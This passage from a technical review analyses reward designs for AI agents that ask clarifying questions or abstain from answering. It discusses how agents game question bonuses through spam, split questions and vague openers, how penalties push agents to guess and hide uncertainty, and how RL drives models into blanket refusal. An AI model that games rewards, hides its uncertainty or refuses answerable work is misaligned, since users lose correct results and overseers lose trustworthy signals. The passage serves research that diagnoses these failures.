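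The trained Qwen model doesn't seem to have started spamming questions, since its precision rose along with its recall. Training on database tasks also improved asking on software tasks, and the reverse, though by less. Trinh and colleagues don't report how many questions the trained model asked. A larger uncertainty is whether it would also question a user whose request was complete. Every task had several gaps, so a policy that always asks a few questions could do well on all of them.

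Rewarding each question also trains the agent to send related questions separately. The tool matches each question to at most one gap, so one message covering two gaps earns 0.3 and gets one answer, while two separate messages earn 0.6 and get both answers. Trinh and colleagues wanted each gap to need its own question, which makes the scoring cleaner, but most people would rather answer two related questions at once.

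### Rewards for information and the open-ended question

Few real tasks come with a list of the information they're missing. *InfoPO* doesn't need one, because it rewards the agent based on how the user's reply affects its next action. After each turn, it compares the probability of that action given the actual reply with its probability if the reply had been "No information found." The reward is the average difference in log-probability per token, which is about zero if the agent ignores the reply.

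A reply can also change the agent's next action without helping with the task, so the openers that worried the designers could earn the information reward. To prevent this, the designers add the information reward to the outcome reward with a variable weight, which they call a gate. The weight is highest when every rollout in a group has the same outcome, and it falls towards zero as the outcomes diverge.

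To see whether vague questions were earning the reward, the designers sorted questions into two classes after the fact. A *targeted clarification* asks for at least one predefined field that the task needs, such as an order ID or a phone number. A *generic open question* is a broad opener that names no such field, such as "How can I help you today?" The labels played no part in training. The designers then compared the full method with a version that had no gate:

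| Measure | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted share of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic share of the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, matched for length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation of response length with information reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
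| Average turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

The length-matched row controls for response length, since one kind of question could earn more simply because it draws longer responses. The designers paired targeted and generic questions whose responses had similar lengths, then averaged the difference in reward. With the gate, targeted questions earned 0.319 more, compared with 0.156 more without matching, which suggests that generic questions got part of their reward from longer responses. Without the gate, generic questions earned 0.055 more even when response lengths were similar, so longer responses don't fully explain their advantage there.

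The agent also performed worse without the gate. Averaged over all the benchmarks, a Qwen2.5 7B agent scored 0.455 with the full method and 0.400 with the gate removed. With the information reward but no outcome reward, it scored 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267. Performance was stable when the information reward had a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, but fell sharply at 2.0.

The gate makes the agent follow the outcome when the outcome is informative, so it offers the least protection on tasks where every rollout fails. Early in training, 76% of the 7B agent's rollout groups on a long customer-service benchmark had identical outcomes, compared with 31–38% on the other two benchmarks. If an agent keeps failing a class of hard tasks, the information reward keeps its highest weight there, and vague questions are most likely to be reinforced.

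### Paying for a question that settles the matter

A reward can also depend on whether a question leaves anything to clear up. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward in AgentAsk, a small module for teams of AI agents. AgentAsk reads each message one agent passes to another and can ask either agent a question before work continues. A question earns +1 if the message then needs no further clarification and −1 if it does. Asking nothing earns 0.

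The rule doesn't check whether the message was unclear in the first place. If it was already clear, a needless question leaves it clear and earns +1, while the correct choice of saying nothing earns 0. Clear messages are in fact the safest place to ask. If s is the chance that a question settles the matter, asking earns s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Lin and colleagues report how often a single question resolved each type of error, which gives the following averages:

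| State of the message | Resolved by one question | Average reward for asking |
|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing | 82.5% | 0.65 |
| An intermediate result is wrong or garbled | 75.4% | 0.51 |
| A name or reference has lost its meaning | 58.3% | 0.17 |
| The task doesn't suit the agent receiving it | 49.5% | −0.01 |
| Nothing is wrong | about 100% | about 1 |

The last row is an inference from the rule and assumes that a needless question does no damage. On that assumption, the term rewards asking most when nothing is wrong.

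A scarcity term limits how many questions the module asks but doesn't steer it towards the right ones. It keeps a sliding count c of questions and subtracts λ(c − 1) once c exceeds 1, so the first question has no penalty, the second loses λ and the third 2λ. The penalty is the same for needless and needed questions, but a needless one is more certain to earn its +1. As the penalty grows, the incentive to ask therefore disappears first for the hardest problems and last for clear messages. The module can also use its unpenalized first question on a message that needs no clarification.

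Other parts of the training counteract this. Lin and colleagues first trained the module on examples labelled by a stronger model, including handoffs where the right choice was to ask nothing. During reinforcement learning, they also rewarded the team's final success, giving that reward more weight over time.

Their experiments don't suggest that the +1 led to spam. They removed parts of the reward in turn, in three agent systems on five benchmarks, and measured the extra running cost the module added. Removing the scarcity term raised the cost in 11 of the 15 combinations, and removing the +1/−1 term raised it in 10. Training on final success alone gave the highest cost in 14, which fits the earlier arithmetic, since an outcome reward doesn't penalize questions. On a set of short programming problems, for example, the extra cost was 7.7% with the full reward, 9.6% without the scarcity term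 and 13.2% with final success alone. Accuracy was 83.55%, 81.34% and 79.66%, respectively.

Running cost is a poor way to detect misplaced questions, though, because a short question about a clear message adds little to it. A small change would remove the incentive to ask such questions. Before asking, the module could also judge whether the message needs clarification, and earn +1 only if clarification was needed before the question and not after it. A question about a clear message would then earn 0, or less than 0 with any penalty for asking.

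### A question on every first turn

Instead of rewarding questions, a developer could require one at the start of every task, and some evidence seems to favour this. Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2025), in *How^2*, studied an agent that makes items in a Minecraft crafting environment and can ask a teacher how to make them. The agent succeeded on 20–21% of tasks without help, and on 50–59%, depending on the teacher, when a teacher answered every question. Its success rate was significantly higher when it first asked the teacher at the start of a task. When it first asked after three or more actions, it did worse than with no teacher, unless the teacher gave exact steps to carry out.

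However, the agent chose when to ask. Late calls may have come mostly on hard tasks, or after the agent had already used its materials badly, and then an earlier question wouldn't necessarily have rescued the attempt. A compulsory question could also add help on fewer than one in ten tasks, because the agent already consulted the teacher on 91–93% of them. On the tasks where it already asked, the requirement could only change the timing.

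The benefit of an early question also depends on whether the agent knows at the start what information it lacks. In the crafting environment, the missing information is usually the recipe, which the agent can ask for before doing anything. In HiL-Bench, many gaps come to light only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written request for each database task, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the agent without access could never investigate. Still, a compulsory first question on such tasks would often have to be a guess or a general question. A larger bonus for earlier questions would encourage the same kinds of questions.

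### Signs of spam during training

The clearest sign of spam is that precision falls while reward rises. In the four-gap example, asking 12 questions instead of 3 raised the reward from 1.0 to 1.4 but cut precision from 67% to 33%. A developer who tracked only reward and recall would see both improve.

Average precision can hide the problem for a while, because a few good early questions make up for several poor later ones. Recording separate hit rates for the first, second, third and later questions helps reveal it. A policy that maximises the bonus has reason to keep asking until the next question's chance of a hit falls to the break-even point, which is between 14% and 17% for the reward in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. If the hit rate of the last questions is approaching that range, the agent is asking as many questions as the reward makes worthwhile.

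The developer can then move the break-even point by changing the penalty for a miss. With four gaps, a hit is worth 0.55 once the terminal reward is included, so the penalty would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.55 for a question to need at least an even chance of hitting to be worth asking. If most of an agent's questions still miss, a penalty that large could stop it from asking at all.

These measurements need tasks where the developer knows what information is missing. A small monitoring set is enough if it includes some tasks with nothing missing, where every question counts as a miss.

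A lenient grader may count vague questions as hits, so they need a different check. Developers can score the questions an agent asked on one task against the gaps in another. A specific question about a pit-stop threshold should match no gap in a task about school ratings. If the hit rate stays well above zero after the swap, the questions would fit almost any task, or the grader is too lenient. The test can use saved rollouts and needs no further training.

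Without a list of gaps, the measures from *InfoPO* can be used instead. The warning signs are a growing share of generic openers among the turns with the highest rewards and a stronger link between response length and reward. The number of turns is less reliable. In two of the three *InfoPO* benchmarks, successful training first raised the number of turns while shortening the agent's messages, and in the third the number of turns fell from the start. More questions early in training can therefore be a good sign, provided they are still about the task.

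## Penalties that teach agents not to ask

An ask cost is the natural remedy for question spam. With a cost c and no bonus, asking raises the agent's reward only if

p1 − p0 > c

If c is larger than k, the burden on the user, the agent loses reward for asking any worthwhile question whose gain lies between k and c, so training steers it towards guessing. Caps on the number of questions and penalties for "unnecessary" ones can have the same effect.

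### The questions that disappear first

The table uses k = 0.05 and lists three details that a request might leave out. The last three columns show what the agent gains by asking under different penalties.

| Missing detail | p0 | p1 | Value of the question | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date format for a report | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| Currency for a price list | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
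| Which of two customers with the same name | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

As the penalty for asking rises, the agent first drops the questions with the smallest gains. At a penalty of 0.2, it stops asking about the date format and the currency, although the user would have been better off if it had asked about both.

A penalty also removes questions whose gain the agent underestimates. Suppose users often ask an agent to delete old records, and one request in ten covers records under a legal hold that the user doesn't mention. If the agent can't tell which requests these are, the gain from asking is 0.1 on average, so at a penalty of k = 0.05 the question is worth asking every time. At a penalty of 0.12, training teaches the agent not to ask in any of the ten cases, including the one where asking would have stopped it from deleting the held records.

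GRPO can discourage asking more than the cost in the formula suggests. Suppose asking raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.95 at a cost of 0.1, for an average gain of 0.05. In a group of four rollouts, two of which ask, all four succeed 58% of the time, and their rewards then differ only by the cost. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this small difference count as much as one between success and failure. Averaged over all possible outcomes for such a group, the rollouts that asked get a normalized score of about −0.44, so training discourages a question that was worth its cost. With p1 at 0.95, asking gets the higher normalized score on average only when p0 is below about 0.61, so the cost of 0.1 has the effect of a cost of 0.34.

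Some rewards penalize asking without an explicit penalty for it. Many training methods discount later rewards, and *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) points out that this stops an agent from asking indefinitely, because the reward shrinks with every step. If each extra step multiplies the reward by 0.9, asking about the date format lowers the expected reward from 0.88 to 0.864.

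A penalty for unnecessary questions looks fairer, but it depends on how the grader decides what was necessary. Suppose the grader deducts u whenever the reply only confirms what the agent would have done anyway. Let q be the chance that the agent would have got it wrong, and assume the reply always puts it right. Asking then pays if

q > u/(1 + u)

At u = 0.3, the agent gains by checking only if it would otherwise be wrong at least 23% of the time, but a user with k = 0.05 would want it to ask once the chance of error reaches 5%. This rule penalizes careful agents most, because they ask about mistakes that are unlikely but do happen. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem of hindsight by listing the missing details in advance and deducting points only for questions that cover none of them.

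### What happens when the cost changes

Berant and colleagues measured the effect of cost most directly. In their reward, accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so a charge of α = 20 per question equals a cost of 0.2 in the formula above. They set α at 0, 2 or 20 at random and allowed at most one question. They used general-knowledge questions (the AmbigQA dataset) and questions about financial documents (PACIFIC). The trained models asked in the following percentages of conversations:

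| Model and dataset | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AmbigQA | 54.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PACIFIC | 35.4 | 29.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, PACIFIC | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

All three models asked 60–67% fewer questions under the highest penalty than under no penalty. If the largest model had asked every question worth more than the penalty and no others, 22% of the questions it asked without a penalty would have been worth less than 2 points of accuracy, 44% between 2 and 20, and a third more than 20.

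It didn't follow them perfectly. For each query, Berant and colleagues used repeated sampling to estimate the best action at each cost, then checked whether the model changed its behaviour where it should. When α rose from 0 to 20, only 49% of the model's changes on AmbigQA were correct, and it made 45% of the changes it should have made. On PACIFIC the figures were 58% and 62%. In some of the wrong changes, the model dropped a question that was still worth asking at α = 20, and in others it dropped one that was never worth asking. Yet averaged over all costs, it asked on 40.3% of ambiguous AmbigQA queries, close to the 35.8% of the estimated best policy, so an agent can ask about the right number of questions while dropping many of the wrong ones.

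Accuracy is reported only as an average over the penalties for asking. On ambiguous queries, the trained model scored 19.9 on AmbigQA and 65.7 on PACIFIC, compared with 16.2 and 55.3 before training. The untrained model's results also give a rough estimate of how much asking helped. Always asking before answering beat never asking by 2.0 points on ambiguous AmbigQA queries and 10.5 points on ambiguous PACIFIC queries, but lowered accuracy on clear queries by 3.7 and 2.7 points, respectively. A penalty of 20 is therefore about twice the average gain on ambiguous PACIFIC queries and ten times the average gain on ambiguous AmbigQA queries.

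The penalty had this effect because it was part of training. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the same instructions without training, its asking rate rose from 23.6% to 49.6% as α went from 0 to 20. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell, as intended, from 33.9% to 22.4%.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same insensitivity in a simpler setting. Seven open-weight models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or take an expert's answer for a score penalty. At the highest penalty, a correct expert answer scored −0.5, while a model's own wrong answer scored 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In four of them, going from no penalty to a small one raised the rate of asking by 12 to 14 percentage points.

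Training on the penalties cut the points that models lost through bad choices by 59–87%, but one control run was more worrying. You et al. trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed penalty instead of a varying one, and an eight-point scan of conditions then found almost no point at which the model switched between asking and answering alone. It did better than the normally trained versions at higher penalties, where asking is rarely worthwhile, but worse than the untrained model when the penalty fell on answering alone. Most likely, it had learned to stop asking whatever the penalty. This was one run of one model, but it suggests that a constant penalty can teach a model not to ask at all, whereas a varying one teaches it to choose when to ask.

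### A robot that can't ask

In Ask-to-Act, a simulated household robot receives a request such as "bring the cup" in a home with several cups. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small vision-language model on this task, with another language model supplying the user's answers. It also trained a version that could not ask questions, and compared both with a baseline that picks a random object of the right kind and delivers it without error.

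| Version | Success in new homes | Success on new kinds of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Can ask | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| Can't ask | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Random choice | 37.3% | 23.7% |

However good this robot is at finding and carrying objects, it still needs to know which cup the user wants. A penalty large enough to stop it from asking any questions would leave it no better than chance at choosing the right cup.

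The actual penalty was much smaller than that. The robot earned 10 for success and lost 0.05 for each question beyond a budget, which by default was the smallest number that could identify the object. It also lost 0.01 per step, and each step of delay reduced the discounted value of success by up to 0.1. Even with all three deductions, an extra question increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of success by more than 1.6 percentage points. This helps explain why the robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. When Ramrakhya and colleagues trained versions with budgets one, two or four questions above the minimum, both success and the number of questions rose with the budget.

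Agents can also fail to ask questions when there is no specific penalty for asking. A version rewarded only for final success, minus the small step penalty, never completed a task and never asked a question, probably because without any successes it could not learn that asking could help.

The experiment allowed only three kinds of yes/no question, about an object's appearance, location or size. To choose among four cups of different colours, the robot may have to ask three times, while a person would ask "which colour?" once. A fixed penalty per question would then penalise the robot three times as much for getting the same information.

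### Prices and caps on long tasks

How a developer limits questions matters most on long tasks, because the number of questions grows while the reward for success stays the same. For example, a short task might have two missing details and a long one ten. In both, the agent guesses each detail correctly 80% of the time, and one wrong guess ruins the result. Each question settles one detail and takes the user two minutes. The short task saves the user 20 minutes of work and the long one saves five hours.

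| Limit on questions | Short task: questions, success | Long task: questions, success |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0.1 per question | 2, 100% | 0, 11% |
| Cap of three, otherwise free | 2, 100% | 3, 21% |
| Cost equal to the share of the saved time that a question uses up | 2, 100% | 10, 100% |

With the flat penalty, asking all ten questions cancels the reward for success, so the best policy is to guess everything. Yet answering the questions would take the user 20 minutes and save five hours. A penalty based on the user's time would still be 0.1 per question on the short task, but less than 0.01 on the long one.

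A cap lets an agent ask questions without penalty up to a limit, then stops it from asking more. The agent has no reason to save questions unless it expects better uses for them, and it may have none left when new details emerge late in the work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a budget of two questions did not improve success over a budget of none. Success rose steadily between budgets of 6 and 16, then levelled off. A tight cap also leaves no room for a question that gets no usable answer. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), which tests clarification before web research, a GPT model got no usable answer in 62% of cases when it could ask once, but in 19% when it could ask three times.

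Caps look better on short tasks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight models to one to three questions in customer service and refused any more, so the agent had to carry on. The caps cut the burden on users by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. But without a cap these agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session, so a limit of three often made no difference.

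Their measure of burden also does more than count questions. Each question adds between 1 and 3 units, with more added if it is hard to read or avoidable. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time, excluding ties. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead penalizes length, once the agent's message passes 100 words or the user's passes 50.

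A penalty based on a person's time is also hard to set, because a simulated user spends no time answering and the developer has to estimate it. The penalty favours questions that people can answer quickly, such as "OK to proceed?", whether or not the agent learns anything from the answer. It should also rise when several agents depend on one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tested a policy that accounts for how one agent's question delays the others. Compared with treating each agent separately, the policy saved 11.2% on average when the person was rarely available and searching for the answer was expensive, though the test used only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely. It saved nothing when the person was always available and searching was still expensive.

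### Guesses without a warning

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the user what it assumed, but a reward that penalises longer answers discourages this. In Berant and colleagues' experiments, the penalty β for each word of the answer was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. Adding "assuming you mean the men's team" lowers the reward by 0.6 points at the lowest β and by 30 at the highest, which is more than the largest penalty for asking a question. As β rose, the share of answers that covered several readings of the query fell from 28.9% to 9.5%. When the penalties for questions and for words are both high, the best remaining choice is a short answer that gives no sign of doubt. Berant and colleagues did not count how many answers left an assumption unstated.

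The reward in Zhao and colleagues' experiment makes guessing at the end even more attractive. On the last turn, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and a further question −2, so an agent that doesn't know the answer scores better by inventing one than by asking. The rule prevents endless questioning, but the agent would also need a way to say what it still doesn't know without scoring worse than it would for a wrong answer.

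Telling an agent that its user is busy can also increase guessing. In *LHAW* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 worked on long tasks with some details removed. When the instructions described a busy executive and told it to "make a reasonable assumption" about minor details, it passed 56% of the checkpoints, compared with 64.9% when the instructions described a supervisor waiting to answer. It did worse with the busy executive even though it chose its questions better, with each one contributing more.

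Agents that make assumptions instead of asking can cause serious problems. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes GPT-4.1 sharing a user's notes with full access because that was the default, although the request suggested the user barely knew the recipient. There is no evidence that a training penalty caused this, and agents guess for many other reasons. To test for a penalty's effect, developers could use the labels in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which separate responses that ask, state an assumption and proceed, or show no awareness of a gap. If asking falls during training and stated assumptions rise by the same amount, the user can still catch the errors. If unaware responses rise instead, the penalty is teaching the agent to hide its uncertainty or to stop noticing it.

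### How large the cost should be

Penalising questions still makes sense, because answering them takes time, interruptions disrupt other work, and an outcome reward alone favours any question that helps at all. Berant and colleagues' untrained model also gave worse answers to clear queries after asking about them. The disagreement is over how large the penalty should be, and developers have used very different values. As a share of the reward for success, the explicit penalty is 0.5% per extra question in Ask-to-Act, 5% in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, and 2% or 20% in Berant and colleagues' experiments.

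Zhang and colleagues offer a way to choose a penalty by calculating the break-even price of attention, at which a user would be indifferent between an agent that asks freely and one with a cap. At their illustrative price of 3% of the task reward per unit, a question costs between 3% and 9%, depending on how well the agent asks it. By that measure, a 20% cost would deter many questions that a typical user would accept. But the tasks differ, and a surgeon in theatre and a student at home would rightly set different prices. This favours training with varied costs, as Berant and colleagues did, over training with one fixed cost.

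### Asking rates on clear and ambiguous tasks

On a clear task p1 equals p0, so with any penalty, asking lowers the agent's expected reward. A well-sized penalty should therefore cut questions on clear tasks first and leave most of those on ambiguous tasks alone. If asking falls by about the same proportion on both, the agent is learning to avoid questions. Suppose it starts by asking on 80% of ambiguous tasks and 40% of clear ones. A fall to 72% and 10% is healthy, while a fall to 55% and 27% is a sign of help avoidance. If there are as many clear tasks as ambiguous ones, the total number of questions drops by the same amount in both cases.

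Berant and colleagues' AmbigQA results pass this test on average. Before training, Gemma 2 9B asked on 66.8% of ambiguous queries and 64.8% of clear ones, so it barely distinguished them. After training, the rates were 40.3% and 26.5%, relative falls of 40% and 59%. But these figures combine all the penalty levels, so at α = 20 asking could still have fallen by the same proportion on both kinds of query.

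Reward can also rise while success falls. In the currency example, with a penalty of 0.2, dropping the question raises the reward by 0.05 and lowers the chance of success by 0.15. When this pattern appears on ambiguous tasks, it suggests that the penalty is too high. To see which questions the agent is dropping, developers can measure the gain from each withheld detail by running the agent with the question forced and with it disabled. Questions with small gains should disappear first. If questions with large gains disappear at the same time, the agent probably can't tell the two kinds apart.

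The interface has to stay the same throughout the comparison. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the same model asked questions in 31.8% of runs under one coding tool and 10.5% under another, with no change in training. The agents also asked more when it was unclear which file or server the user meant, but not when the user's aim was vague, so the test set needs both kinds of ambiguity. The comparison has to start early, because once an agent stops asking, its rollouts no longer show what a question would have gained.

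## How training pushes asking to always or never

The thresholds above describe an agent that picks the action with the higher reward on each task. Training instead adjusts one set of weights in small steps, using rollouts from the current policy, and the result often lies far beyond the threshold. The smaller model in Jha et al. could answer about half of its questions but ended up answering none. A fixed-penalty run by You et al. hardly ever switched between asking and answering alone.

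In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues explain how this can happen to a model that earns 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *KARL* and *TIAR* try to prevent the same failure. All three papers study abstention, and none of their experiments trained an agent to ask a question and then continue with the reply, so applying their results to asking takes a separate argument.

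### One gate for every question

Che and colleagues treat the choice to answer or abstain as a gate. The model computes a number v for each question and answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

At v = 2 it answers 88% of the time, at v = 0 half the time, and at v = −7 less than once in a thousand.

Two forces move v. The reward pushes it by m, the average score for answering, which is p − (1 − p)L if the chance of being right is p. The other force pulls it back towards its original value, v0. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which they measure with KL divergence, a standard gauge of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A coefficient β, typically between 0.001 and 0.05, sets its strength. Together, the two forces change v in proportion to

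σ'(v) × [m − β(v − v0)]

The factor σ'(v) is the slope of the gate and equals σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). It peaks at 0.25, when the model answers half the time, and shrinks towards zero as the model nears always or never answering. Other researchers had already shown that a reward's push fades this way. Che and colleagues add that the pull back to the original model has the same factor, so it also fades just when it is needed.

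Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. At L = 4.5, answering a hard question earns −3.13 on average and answering an easy one earns 0.73, so answering everything earns −2.36. If a single v governs all the questions, and v0 = 2 and β = 0.001, the forces are:

| v | Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull towards the original |
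|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.59 | 0.0005 |
| −3 | 4.7% | −0.11 | 0.0002 |
| −7 | 0.09% | −0.002 | 0.00001 |

Both forces shrink, but the push stays hundreds of times as strong as the pull. They would balance only when v reached about −2,350. For a model that began by answering 88% of questions, the drift penalty for never answering is also small, at 2.1, or 0.002 after multiplying by β, while answering everything loses 2.36 per question. A penalty that compared the models in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the share of questions answered approached zero, but standard training doesn't use it.

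In this example, the model also stops answering the easy questions, on which it would gain 0.73 each time. That couldn't happen if each question had its own v, because the gate would then close on the hard questions, open on the easy ones and end up close to Chow's rule. Che and colleagues show that the collapse needs three conditions, and that removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models they analyse:

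- Answering everything loses score on average. With a penalty L, this means the average chance of a right answer is below L/(1 + L).
- Questions share a bounded readout. The gate reads every question through one signal with a limited range, plus a constant common to all of them, so losses on hard questions lower v for easy ones.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training, and not a decision that someone makes afterwards from its stated confidence.

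The average reward improves throughout training. Once answers are rare, σ'(v) is roughly equal to the answer rate, so the answer rate falls at a speed proportional to its square, and the average reward approaches zero from below like −1/t, where t is training time. In the example, if the model starts by answering 10% of questions, the reward rises from −0.24 to about −0.08 at t = 10, −0.01 at t = 100 and −0.001 at t = 1,000, while the answer rate falls to 3%, 0.4% and 0.04%. The full theorem allows for logarithmic factors and lists conditions that a developer can check in the training logs.

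The collapse need not be permanent. As long as the model answers occasionally, training gives more weight to the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones, and the gate can eventually reopen for the easy ones. But that weight grows only logarithmically with training time. In one simulation with a weak signal, the gate was still shut on every question after ten million units of time.

### Why the size of the penalty stops mattering

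The 1/t law describes plain reinforcement learning, without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Che and colleagues find that this division speeds up the collapse at first, with the reward approaching zero like 1/t². Once most groups contain at most one answer, the division also changes what the model learns.

Take a group of eight in which seven rollouts abstain and one gives a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4.5, the rewards are −4.5 and seven zeros. The average is −0.56 and the standard deviation 1.49, so the wrong answer's normalized score is −2.65, or minus the square root of 7. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the score is again −2.65. A right answer scores +2.65. The expected score for answering is therefore

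(2p − 1)√7

which is positive whenever p exceeds 0.5. The penalty of 4.5 was supposed to put the threshold at 0.82. A question that the model gets right 70% of the time loses 0.65 per answer under the designed reward, but earns an average normalized score of 1.06 in such groups. Training then encourages answers that the penalty was meant to stop. Safe credit disappears from the calculation in the same way. If the seven abstentions earn 0.3 each, all that matters is whether the answer earned more or less than 0.3.

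When answers are common, the penalty again works as intended and pushes the model towards abstaining on the 70% question. The two effects balance at an answer rate on the order of one divided by the group size. If each question had its own gate, the model would keep answering this one at roughly that rate whatever penalty the developer chose, so raising the penalty from 4.5 to 9 would make little difference.

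If all eight rollouts abstain, every normalized score is zero. At an answer rate of 0.1%, all eight abstain in 99.2% of groups. A common remedy is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, but Che and colleagues show that the policy collapses just as fast per rollout, because each training step moves it further but needs proportionally more rollouts.

### Silenced within ten steps

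To test the theory, Che and colleagues first trained only a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen model. When there was less than one answer per group on average, changing the penalty made no difference, as predicted. The answer rate below which the penalty stopped mattering fell by a factor of 3.8 when they quadrupled the group size, close to the predicted 4.

They then trained whole models on short factual questions, 80% of which the model usually got wrong and 20% of which it nearly always got right. The first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. Their training method didn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out GRPO's normalization as the cause.

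Qwen2.5-1.5B almost stopped answering questions in all three runs. On 500 held-out questions that it could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When forced to answer the same questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. Che and colleagues repeated each run with the same random draws but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had stopped the model from answering the easy ones. By the end, the reward's gradient on a fixed test batch was zero, compared with 108 in the control run, and the pull towards the original model was below 0.0000000002.

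A single run with Qwen2.5-7B showed both the collapse and the late recovery. This model started out more cautious: when allowed to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. The median probability fell to around 0.0001 by step 10, stayed there for about 6,000 steps, and rose to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The recovery was incomplete, as the average probability was only 0.65.

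These runs show that the mechanism occurs in a trained language model, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues built the training mix to meet the first condition, used one family of models, and didn't test refusals in free wording, where no single token determines whether the model refuses. They also note that *TruthRL* and *TIAR* reduced errors without runaway refusal, and suggest that their training questions may not have met the first condition. Still, the condition isn't unusual. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark of factual knowledge launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Training questions need not be that hard, but developers who want to teach abstention tend to choose hard ones.

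### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns

2 × (1 if right, else 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Only after training does the developer set a threshold and withhold the answers whose confidence falls below it. The reward's pull on c is 2(p − c). It has no factor that vanishes when the model becomes cautious, because the model always produces a report and always learns from it.

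The bonus for being right has to be larger than 1. With the Brier score alone, an honest model with a 40% chance of success averages 0.76 and one with a 10% chance averages 0.91, so a model could raise its reward by getting worse at hard questions and reporting lower confidence. With the bonus of 2, the averages are 1.56 and 1.11, so the more accurate model gets the higher reward.

At 1.5B parameters, this training raised the share of answerable questions that cleared the threshold from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run reached 98% and 94%. Reported confidence has to be scored over its whole range, as a simulated variant shows. When Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, the learned confidence moved to the threshold and stopped there, and the deployed model did no better or worse at every setting. A small added component read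 the confidence from the model's internal state, and the method may work less well when the model puts its confidence into words, such as "I'm 70% sure". Zhang and colleagues likewise advise training for accuracy and deciding afterwards which answers to withhold.

### Rewards that track what the model knows

Other researchers keep abstention as an action and change its reward. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues trained two models on questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. With a fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1, abstention rose quickly in the first steps while accuracy fell. This was worst in the runs with the smallest batches of 64, where the model reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. The table gives percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on held-out questions after training with the best batch size:

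| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| *KARL* | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

*KARL* uses a group of eight rollouts to judge what the model knows. If any rollout is right, the question counts as solvable, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1. Suppose the other seven rollouts all attempt a question, each with a chance p of success. Abstaining then earns 2(1 − p)^7 − 1 on average and attempting earns 2p − 1. The two are equal when p is about 0.20, far below the usual break-even point of 0.5. In a group of four, the break-even point rises to about 0.32. This increase fits a test by Gao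 and colleagues, in which abstention rose from 40.6% to 56.8% when they cut the group size from eight to four.

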